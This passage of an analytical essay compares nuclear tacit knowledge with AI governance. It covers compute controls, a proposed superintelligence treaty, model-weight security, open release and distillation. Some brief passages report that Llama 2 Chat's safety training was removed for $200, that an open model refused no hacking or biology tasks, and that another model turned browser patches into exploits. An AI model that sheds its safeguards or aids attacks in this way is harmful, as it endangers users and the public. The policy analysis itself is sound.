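Britain had more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the American work. They could list the bomb's parts, but they often did not know how to make them. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, and they had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. They also changed the design, because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb. In 1944 planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial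 staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons.

These dates do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because each of these countries also had to produce fissile material, usually a much bigger job than designing the bomb. Livermore, founded in 1952, could use American stocks of fissile material and read the files from Los Alamos. Its first two bombs still fizzled, and one failed to destroy the tower it was mounted on. Inexperience was only part of the explanation, because Livermore had deliberately tried an unfamiliar material instead of copying a proven design.

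Pakistan may be a better test. Dennis cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons, but this apparently did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. If the reports are correct, Pakistan still had to learn how to build a bomb even though it had both the instructions and the material.

Iraq tried to solve the problem by buying furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant software abroad. When inspectors examined the programme in 1991, after some fifteen years, it still had no final design. Its main weakness was a lack of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also forced it to take a harder route to fissile material.

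Some of the historical evidence counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. As far as they could tell, every country that followed the United States succeeded with its first test. Four of those countries went on to build hydrogen bombs, and three of them made the step from the atomic bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that tacit knowledge probably matters most for a country's first bomb.

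### Friction and delay

MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore concluded that, after a long enough break, even a state with detailed records would need considerable effort to rebuild its arsenal. Much of the work would be reinvention, and other countries might detect it before it succeeded. They compared tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and can make an unstable situation more stable.

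They also listed reasons for caution. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible and which approaches had worked. They could recruit people with related skills from nuclear power or the arms industry, and they might be content with a crude weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that people who obtained fissile material could make a bomb with readily available equipment. Teller dismissed the idea, and Taylor later signed a more cautious analysis that put greater weight on skill. No one is known to have tried it. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi added that permanent disarmament is ultimately a political problem.

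Dennis accepts most of their evidence but draws a more modest conclusion. He calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without tacit knowledge will have more early failures, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to act. He also points out that tacit skills can be built into machines. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a PCR machine and train people to use it. As more skills are built into machines, uninvention becomes harder.

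### After the tests stopped

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, which put part of the argument to a practical test. During an earlier pause that began in 1958, senior people left and those who remained came to trust their computer codes too much. A later test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

This time the government paid for a substitute, the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses simulation and laboratory experiments to find and fix faults in ageing warheads (Ritchie 2023). In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie draws on a study by Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke, who interpret the programme as a kind of repair. The laboratories rebuilt their facilities, reorganised themselves around simulation and adopted stewardship as their new purpose. Sims and Henke argue that knowledge about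 weapons always needs upkeep and revision. The programme weakens the case for uninvention, because it suggests that an institution that loses one way of understanding its weapons may be able to replace it with another. It also supports Law's view of durability, since the replacement took enormous investment.

The ability to test survived less well. A 1993 directive required the laboratories to be able to test within two to three years of an order. A 2021 report from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that they would struggle because the teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer in use. John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos manager, said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Within about thirty years, a rich government that wanted to keep this skill had largely lost it, even though it kept its weapons.

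Ritchie uses the American experience to show how a whole weapons industry might decline. He borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which production stops but the people, equipment and institutions remain, and strong decline, in which these are lost too. In the 1990s the United States was drifting from weak towards strong decline. The closure of the Rocky Flats plant ended production of an important warhead, and officials thought it would take at least 12 years to re-establish its work elsewhere. The government then acted to stop the decline. Ritchie concludes that disarmament could become very hard to reverse, but never impossible, because a determined enough state could probably rearm.

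### Chips and fissile material

Writers on AI governance often draw on this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look for lessons in it. Writers often compare chips to fissile material. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nobody can build a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, or an advanced AI model without advanced chips, and few have ever been able to obtain either on a large scale.

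The nuclear comparison is a good one for producing new frontier models, but it has limits. A bomb of a given design needs a minimum amount of fissile material, which depends on physics and does not fall from year to year. AI has no equivalent minimum, because a developer with fewer chips can train for longer or build a smaller model, and reaching a given level of ability takes less computation each year.

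Uranium is also easier to classify than a chip. *Governability by design*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, notes that enrichment is an obvious marker of whether uranium is for civil or military use. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, so an inspector can learn a lot from a sample. An H100 chip is the same whether it runs a weather forecast or helps plan a cyberattack, so an inspector has to find out what it is doing as well as where it is.

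AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues against the analogy. It contrasts nuclear technology, which depends on scarce and geographically concentrated raw materials, with technical knowledge and trained models, which people can copy indefinitely. But this compares the physical part of one technology with the copyable part of the other. Bomb designs are also easy to copy, as Fuchs showed, and chips are not. Both technologies need scarce materials, written knowledge and people with practical experience. The important difference is that a finished bomb is a physical object, while a trained model is data that people can copy.

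### Skill in training, and the finished weights

Training a frontier model takes experienced engineers as well as chips. They have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, judge whether a strange result comes from faulty hardware or bad data, and decide what to change when a run goes wrong. Chip factories rely on similar experience. A government that suddenly acquired 100,000 chips might therefore start as badly as Livermore did.

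But chip controls are unlikely to make this skill disappear. Tacit knowledge decays when people stop practising, and a company short of chips keeps training models with the ones it has. It may even get better at working with limited hardware. Published training software also spreads some of the skill, as the PCR machine did. The nuclear record therefore supports using chip controls to delay rivals more than it supports hoping that they will forget how to build models.

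The nuclear comparison changes once a model has been trained. MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Neural networks partly get around it by learning from examples, so their weights can store abilities that nobody knows how to write down as rules. The weights themselves are still explicit under MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, because they are numbers in a computer file that people can store, copy and transfer impersonally. It is as if Los Alamos could save a senior designer's judgement to a disk and send it to a stranger, who would need suitable hardware and some technical ability to use it, but not a ten-year apprenticeship.

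Anyone with two copies of a model's weights can also compare them number by number to check that they are the same. The weapons designers, by contrast, could never be sure that two bombs built to the same drawings were the same, because suppliers changed materials, experienced workers left, and components decayed.

The nuclear precedent applies only to the production of new AI models. If a country lost its chip factories and experienced training teams, it would probably have to relearn much of the work before it could build a better model. But its existing models would keep their abilities, as would any stolen or downloaded copies.

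## The view that chips and datacentres are a lasting point of control

Supporters of compute governance accept that a finished model is easy to copy, so they argue that governments should act earlier, while developers are still making the model, by controlling compute, the input that is hardest to hide. Sastry and colleagues set out this case at length in a 2024 paper. Its 19 authors, who included five OpenAI employees as well as researchers from universities and research institutes, disagreed about which of the policies they described would be wise.

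### Why start with the hardware

Sastry and colleagues thought AI would need what most industries have, government regulation of products and punishment for misuse, but that these would not be enough for the worst risks. One copy of a model runs on so little hardware that no regulator could find every copy, and thieves or foreign spies might hold some of them. A single use can also do great harm, however little computing it takes. For example, someone can use a model to design a new pathogen and pass the design to anyone.

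Governments could instead watch the data, algorithms, skilled people and compute that go into a model. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years. Over the same period, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, or by a factor of less than 100 in total. Developers got most of the rest by spending more money on more chips.

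AI developers spent the money because more compute produced better models. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's errors on its training task fall smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that AI's breakthroughs had come mostly from simple methods that could use more computation, and much less from knowledge that researchers built in by hand. Scaling laws don't reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, so compute is only a rough measure of danger, but nobody has a better one that works before training starts.

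### Four properties of compute

Large AI clusters are detectable. Amazon's cloud division announced one with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 datacentres could draw over 100 megawatts in 2023. A satellite can find such a building, though a determined government might put a cluster underground. Satellite images cannot show what the chips inside are doing, and most large datacentres hold ordinary servers, so an inspector also needs the operator's records.

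Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. A chip doing one person's work cannot do another's at the same time. But once somebody publishes data or an algorithm, everyone can use it at once. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Officials can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and connections. There is no similar measure of talent. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields. Sastry and colleagues add that civil liberties rightly limit what governments may do to control people.

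The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. By comparison, each dual-use good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. AI chips also made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a government could track them without affecting the chips in cars and washing machines. Unlike uranium, however, AI chips give off no radiation that border guards could detect.

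Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the finished model, on the four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the ones for compute apply to datacentres; a laptop would score much lower. The trained model scores high on concentration because only a few dozen organisations work at the frontier. Its medium score for excludability seems fair if the developer keeps the weights secret, but too high if the weights are already on the internet.

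### Three powers

Sastry and colleagues describe three powers that these properties could give governments. The first is visibility, the ability to know who is developing advanced AI. Before October 2023, the US government usually learned about a new model when the company announced it. That month, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers who rented enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations, but his successor revoked the order. That much compute would have cost at least $100 million, so the rule would have affected hardly anyone but large companies. Governments could go further and keep an international registry of AI chips, with every sale and resale reported. Better information might also ease tensions between rivals. In the Cold War, the United States built up its missile force partly because it had overestimated the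 Soviet one.

Allocation is the power to influence who gets compute. The United States and Britain have both set up national computing resources for academics who cannot afford commercial prices. The remote-access rule that Morrison Foerster describes uses the same power to withhold compute from Chinese companies. A much bolder idea is a compute reserve, modelled loosely on a central bank. One or more governments would buy most of the leading AI chips at market prices and release them at a rate that depended on how well society was coping. At a six-monthly review, for instance, the reserve might fill half of every order and rent out the remaining chips for less risky work in the meantime. Sastry and colleagues point out that societies rarely trust officials to set the pace of a whole technical field.

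The third power is enforcement, which cloud companies could carry out. A developer might have to submit an independent audit before its cloud provider supplied chips for a large deployment, and the provider could cut off developers that broke the rules, much as hosting companies shut down websites that sell illegal drugs. Other proposals would build the rules into the chips. A very large training run might start only after several parties had approved it with digital signatures, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open.

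In 2024 this last group of ideas was speculative, as the paper says repeatedly. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Lennart Heim (2025), one of the paper's lead authors, described work on verification systems that would let governments and companies "trust math over people". He also said that the wider field of technical AI governance had grown from a niche specialty to hundreds of practitioners. This is progress in research, and governments can already use visibility and allocation without waiting for it.

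### Dangers and blind spots

Some of the strongest objections to compute governance appear in the paper itself, which calls it "a double-edged sword". A state that can see who is computing what, and can switch it off, could use that power to watch its citizens or entrench an authoritarian government. Companies might capture the regulator and use licences to keep out competitors. Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard have warned about concentrated power, and Thierer adds that digital industries grew quickly because people did not need permission to enter them. The information that regulators collect could also leak. If one office knew how every leading developer trained its models, it would be an obvious target for spies, and an official who moved to a rival company would take valuable knowledge along.

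Sastry and colleagues propose that governments leave consumer hardware and non-AI chips alone, collect as little private information as they can, and restrict compute in advance only where the possible harm is too great to compensate for afterwards. They also propose that governments review the rules at least once a year and make them subject to the courts. These safeguards are sensible in a country with independent courts, but they offer less protection from a government that wants to abuse the power, since it could drop them and keep the registry.

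Compute controls are also badly suited to small, specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. The Biden order tried to deal with this by making its threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But a threshold low enough to catch every dangerous specialised model would also catch a lot of harmless research. Small changes to a large model can matter too. Researchers used $200 and one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, which then answered most harmful requests.

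Exempting consumer hardware becomes riskier as algorithms and chips improve, because people can do more with exempt machines. A government must then either accept the added risk or extend its controls to ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues would accept the risk. They expect dangerous abilities to spread eventually, and think compute policy may affect when and to whom they spread more than whether they do. In the meantime, they argue, those with the most compute should use it to build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases.

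The claim that chips and datacentres offer lasting control therefore applies only to the most advanced AI, where better algorithms help the owners of large clusters as well as everyone else.

### From reporting to a treaty

Supporters differ greatly in how much control they propose. The mildest proposals require companies to report large clusters and training runs. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Holders of AI hardware would report how much computation it performed, and member states would agree on legal limits.

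Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI far more intelligent than humans. They think such an AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

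Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union imposes extra duties on developers. Even Qwen3-8B, the Alibaba model small enough to fit on a memory stick, would have been illegal to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the datacentre.

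Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because of how long a secret training run would take. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore reach the monitored range easily but would take much longer to reach the banned range. According to the draft's commentary, sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 are, and sites with fewer than 100 are expected to be difficult to find. Compute is attractive to regulators because it can be detected, but the small clusters this treaty would need to find are the hardest to detect.

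The treaty would also ban work on more capable general AI, because algorithmic progress lets smaller runs achieve more. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, could match what 10^24 achieves now. Some advances come in jumps, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which gave about two years' worth of progress by itself. Treaty members would check on one another through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

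This is a large concession, because compute was supposed to be the input that governments could control without controlling ideas and people, and the most ambitious plan for controlling it depends on controlling both. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. When critics object that the treaty would help authoritarians, they answer that the present course is worse, because control of a superintelligence might end up with between one and ten people. That answer depends on their forecast, so anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, or that so few people would control it, will see little justification for a system that tracks scientists.

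The draft treats existing models differently. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many with public weights. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from running them. A treaty could still limit further training, which the draft caps at 10^23 FLOP for older models. If a model that was dangerous merely to run already existed, governments would also have to police inference, with far more intrusive measures, so Scher and colleagues want the ban in place before such a model exists.

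### How the case stood in 2026

In a 2023 interview, *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim said that the American export controls were aimed at chips for training AI in datacentres. People imagined that they were aimed at chips for tanks and rockets, but he said those chips are closer to the one in a washing machine. The interview's title already implied that the era of compute governance would end.

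Later assessments were more doubtful about what the controls could achieve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argued that controls on chips and hardware alone would not prevent China from developing advanced AI further. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to stop China altogether, but it matters much less to Sastry and colleagues, who expected only to influence timing. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would work if governments adopted it at once, but they saw early signs of trouble in models that improve by using more compute on each answer, because the treaty's limits apply mainly to training.

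By December 2026 the immediate question was political, because a government can trade away the leverage a chokepoint gives it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said the American government could either bargain with China over the controls or enforce them vigorously, but that a path between the two was more likely.

### A narrow neck

Law would agree that AI needs a material base. Supporters of compute governance also think that this base has a bottleneck, where a few companies make a product that everyone needs, and that the bottleneck will last long enough for controls to be useful.

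Like Law's prison walls, three of the four properties work only in the right surroundings, although they sound like physical facts about chips, which are solid and countable and use a lot of power. A chip is excludable only if its owner wants to exclude the right people, and a large cluster is easy to detect only while developers have a reason to build large clusters. Sastry and colleagues similarly warn that the case for governing compute rests on empirical facts that could change.

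The most important of these claims are:

- Frontier models will keep needing more compute. If the trends that Sastry and colleagues cite continued, one leading training run in 2032 would cost about 2.2 per cent of America's GDP, similar to the yearly cost of the Apollo programme, so spending may slow before then.
- Developers will keep training at a few large sites. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to train a frontier model across huge numbers of scattered machines.
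- AI chips will remain distinct from consumer chips. No law of physics prevents somebody from linking thousands of gaming GPUs, and a motivated buyer might accept the loss of speed.
- No second supply chain will appear soon, even though the restrictions give countries a stronger reason to build one.
- The gravest dangers will come from the largest models or from use on a very large scale.
- Governments will keep enforcing the controls, and will use the time they gain to prepare.

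## The view that capability persists in the weights

Critics of compute governance argue that it loses its power over a model once training ends, because the developer then has a file that people can copy. Some would stop trying to control models and let everyone have them. Others want developers to guard the weights much more closely, because they expect no second chance to control a model after its weights leak.

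### A cost paid once

The American research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights embody everything that money bought, including data and improvements in method as well as compute, and anyone who wants to rebuild them must pay for all of it again. Someone who copies the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, and compute for inference, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and an expert may be able to infer it from the weights.

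At half a cent per thousand tokens, a thief would have to generate about 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 16 billion answers of a thousand tokens each, before using GPT-4 cost as much as the $78 million spent making it. The price assumes a busy datacentre. Someone running a few chips would pay more per token, but not enough to change the comparison much.

Even the largest files are easy to move. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 6 terabytes, about 375 times the size of Qwen3-8B. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy them in about 13 hours.

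### Open release

The simplest way for weights to get out is for the developer to publish them. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, traces this practice to academic science. Researchers share a model so that others can check its performance, and because the best description of a model is the model itself. Models therefore have what Shevlane calls "diplomatic immunity", in that scientists treat them as knowledge even though anyone who downloads one also gets a working machine.

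OpenAI tried two alternatives, releasing GPT-2 in stages, with the more capable versions held back at first, and offering GPT-3 only through an online service. The provider of such a service can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or correct a fault for everyone at once. A company that publishes the weights permanently gives up these abilities. RAND therefore saw no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

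The safeguards are just as hard to repair. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Z.ai could publish a more cautious version, but it could not make existing users switch.

A model's release also becomes harder to reverse, in Callon's sense, when other people build on the model. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now sell products based on Chinese open models. Sanctions against the Chinese companies would therefore create legal problems for American ones. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* raises this difficulty, even though it argues for sanctions.

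Some people think open release is the right policy. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) opposed a plan to license the developers of the most capable models. He reasoned that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so a regulator who insists on safety must keep the public away from the full model and offer only a narrow service. The few people with full access would then have far more power than everyone else. Criminals could still get the full model through bribery, blackmail or theft, and rich organisations could build their own by spending $100 million or so. Howard preferred to publish models, regulate risky uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories.

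Howard argues more convincingly that secrets leak than that openness is safe. He expected well-meaning users to outnumber attackers and to find the threats first. That is plausible for software, where one person's fix can protect millions of users, but much less so for a new pathogen, where a single attacker may be enough. He also warned that the effects of licensing might be impossible to undo, but releasing a model is harder to reverse, because a legislature can at least repeal a licensing law and nobody can recall a published model.

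A newer version of the argument is about timing. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that open models had come close enough to the best closed ones to settle the debate over restricting Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic. Uren interpreted a warning about AI and hacking from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies as meaning that they no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from criminals. But if open models are some months behind, restricting Mythos still gives defenders those months to repair their systems. Whether the debate is moot therefore depends on how much they can repair in that time.

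### Theft

RAND started from the same facts as Howard and concluded that developers must secure the weights before they leak. By 2024, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and protect them even while the model is running.

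They also suggested physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This would exploit the weights' size, the one thing that makes them awkward to steal. Suppose a closed model is as big as Kimi K3.1 Pro and its outgoing connection carries one megabyte per second. Legitimate users could still receive about 200,000 tokens of text every second, but a thief would need 69 days to extract the model's 6 terabytes, which would give security staff time to notice.

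RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary defences might take about five years to develop. Any government that relies on secrecy to keep the best models from a rival is therefore relying on defences that may not exist before 2029.

A sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the know-how behind the models and identifies 44 ways it can get out. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its best ideas are also in code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads, and an employee can give one away in a conversation at a conference. This complicates the claim that capability sits in the weights, because a thief who takes the methods may be able to make the next model with fewer chips, whereas the weights alone provide one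 model and some clues to how its developers made it.

### Distillation

A competitor can also acquire part of a model's ability without getting the weights, by training its own model on that model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these examples.

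The extra training took very little computation. Assuming 2,000 tokens per example and one pass through the data, the usual rule of thumb gives about 9 × 10^18 FLOP. That is about six and a half hours of work for one H100, although a model with 72 billion parameters needs the memory of several. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about four million times as much computation. But the researchers started from a model that was already strong, and Alibaba had paid for the large training run that produced it.

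Companies have since distilled models on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

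In September 2026 the US government made a broader accusation when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. China's embassy in Washington had already denied such charges, TechRadar reported, and said that Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, and American companies routinely distil their own models, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using distillation to build competing ones.

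The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence does not settle this. Before the agencies made their accusation, Just Security noted that the debate rested on disclosures by the companies that said they were victims, and that nobody had shown how central distillation was to any one developer. The agencies added names and dates, but they inferred distillation's importance from the scale of the campaigns and did not measure how good the models would have been without it. Some of their details are also puzzling. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for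 its V3 and R1, yet R1 came out in January 2025, months before either. Perhaps they meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

They also reported that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Fable 5 was publicly available from early June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used that data only in the last weeks of K3's development. However, the agencies say Moonshot had been distilling older American models since at least mid-2025.

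Distillation probably shortens post-training greatly but does much less for pretraining. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens, whereas Alibaba trained even the small Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion. This difference suggests that distillers still need a capable model to start from, although token counts understate the value of good answers, which can teach skills that ordinary web text rarely shows. A White House memorandum of April 2026 also accepted that distillers cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

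Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that distillation strengthens the case for them because doing it at scale takes advanced chips. This is convincing for a developer building a frontier model, but much less so for a team that wants to add one skill to a downloaded model. For that team, an American datacentre has already done the compute-intensive work, and only text crosses the border. AI companies can look for suspicious patterns or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, but they cannot prevent this kind of distillation completely while they sell answers to the public.

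### A file and its equipment

Latour's term "immutable mobile" fits model weights better than it fits most of the objects he and Law applied it to. A carrack needed a crew to hold it together on the way to Calicut, but weights can sit on a disk for years and arrive unchanged.

The weights need much more at their destination, as Law and Mol's London experiment did in Gabon: a group of chips with enough memory, a program to run the model, electricity and someone who can keep it all running. Like Law's shipwrecked pilot, a disk containing Kimi K3.1 Pro can do nothing without the things it depends on.

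Supporters of chip controls can fairly give this answer to the claim that capability sits in the weights, but they concede a lot by doing so. Running a copied model takes a much smaller network than making it did. Llama 3.1 405B took thousands of H100s to train, but about a dozen can hold it. Its users also don't need the training data, the failed experiments or the engineers who kept the training run going. The Portuguese had to create much of the receiving end of their system themselves, whereas someone who obtains a set of weights can often rent suitable machines and download free software to run the model.

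Weights are also easier to change than the word "immutable" implies. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and anyone who downloads it can train it again for their own purposes. In this respect an open-weight model resembles the Zimbabwean bush pump more than the carrack. Further training also makes copies harder to police, because it can change every weight slightly while preserving most of the model's abilities. An inspector looking for an exact match would then find none.

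### Recall, use and keeping pace

People who say that capability persists in the weights may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that nobody can recall the weights, that people can use them anywhere, or that whoever holds them keeps pace with the best models.

The claim about recall is the best supported, at least for published models. Stolen weights differ slightly, because a government that steals a model has reason to keep it to itself. There might then be only a few copies, which the original owner could in principle sabotage if it knew where they were.

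Using a model requires hardware, and a 6-terabyte model will not run on a phone. But a user with a narrow purpose may not need much hardware. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies will continue to publish fixes, so a model that never improves could keep finding new targets.

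Whether open-weight models keep pace with closed ones is a separate question. Raschka measured how far they are behind by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
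| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag varies with the test. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own general index between January and May 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking skills, it put the lag at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better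 guide. All these figures leave out unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

A lag of a few months is evidence against the hope that chip controls would keep Chinese developers far behind. American restrictions were in force throughout the period in the table, and three of its five models are Chinese. But the figures compare each new open model with the closed models of its day, so they show that developers keep training new models and giving them away, not that a copied file stays close to the frontier.

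Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates the difference. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December because the weights had not changed. Anyone who wants to stay no more than three months behind has to replace the model regularly, and so depends on whoever trains the replacements. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up" as the best closed ones take on more valuable tasks. Moonshot or Amazon could keep its next model private, and a developer that cannot get enough chips may have no comparable model to publish.

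## The view that computing is too widespread to control, and the evidence from distributed training

Some critics think the dispute over chips and weights starts from a mistake about what AI is. The internet governance scholar Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, argues that "AI" is a vague label for things people do with a worldwide digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software. On this account, people could see in the 1940s that machine learning was possible, and AI has improved since then because all four parts of the ecosystem have improved. The problems people now blame on AI also appeared earlier in the history of computing and the internet.

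Mueller concludes that governing AI cannot be clearly separated from governing computing. A government serious about governing AI would have to control the production of chips and other devices, along with cloud companies, networks, data and software. No single state has authority over all of these. He thinks current proposals generally ignore this, and that many are unworkable or would centralise power to an extraordinary degree.

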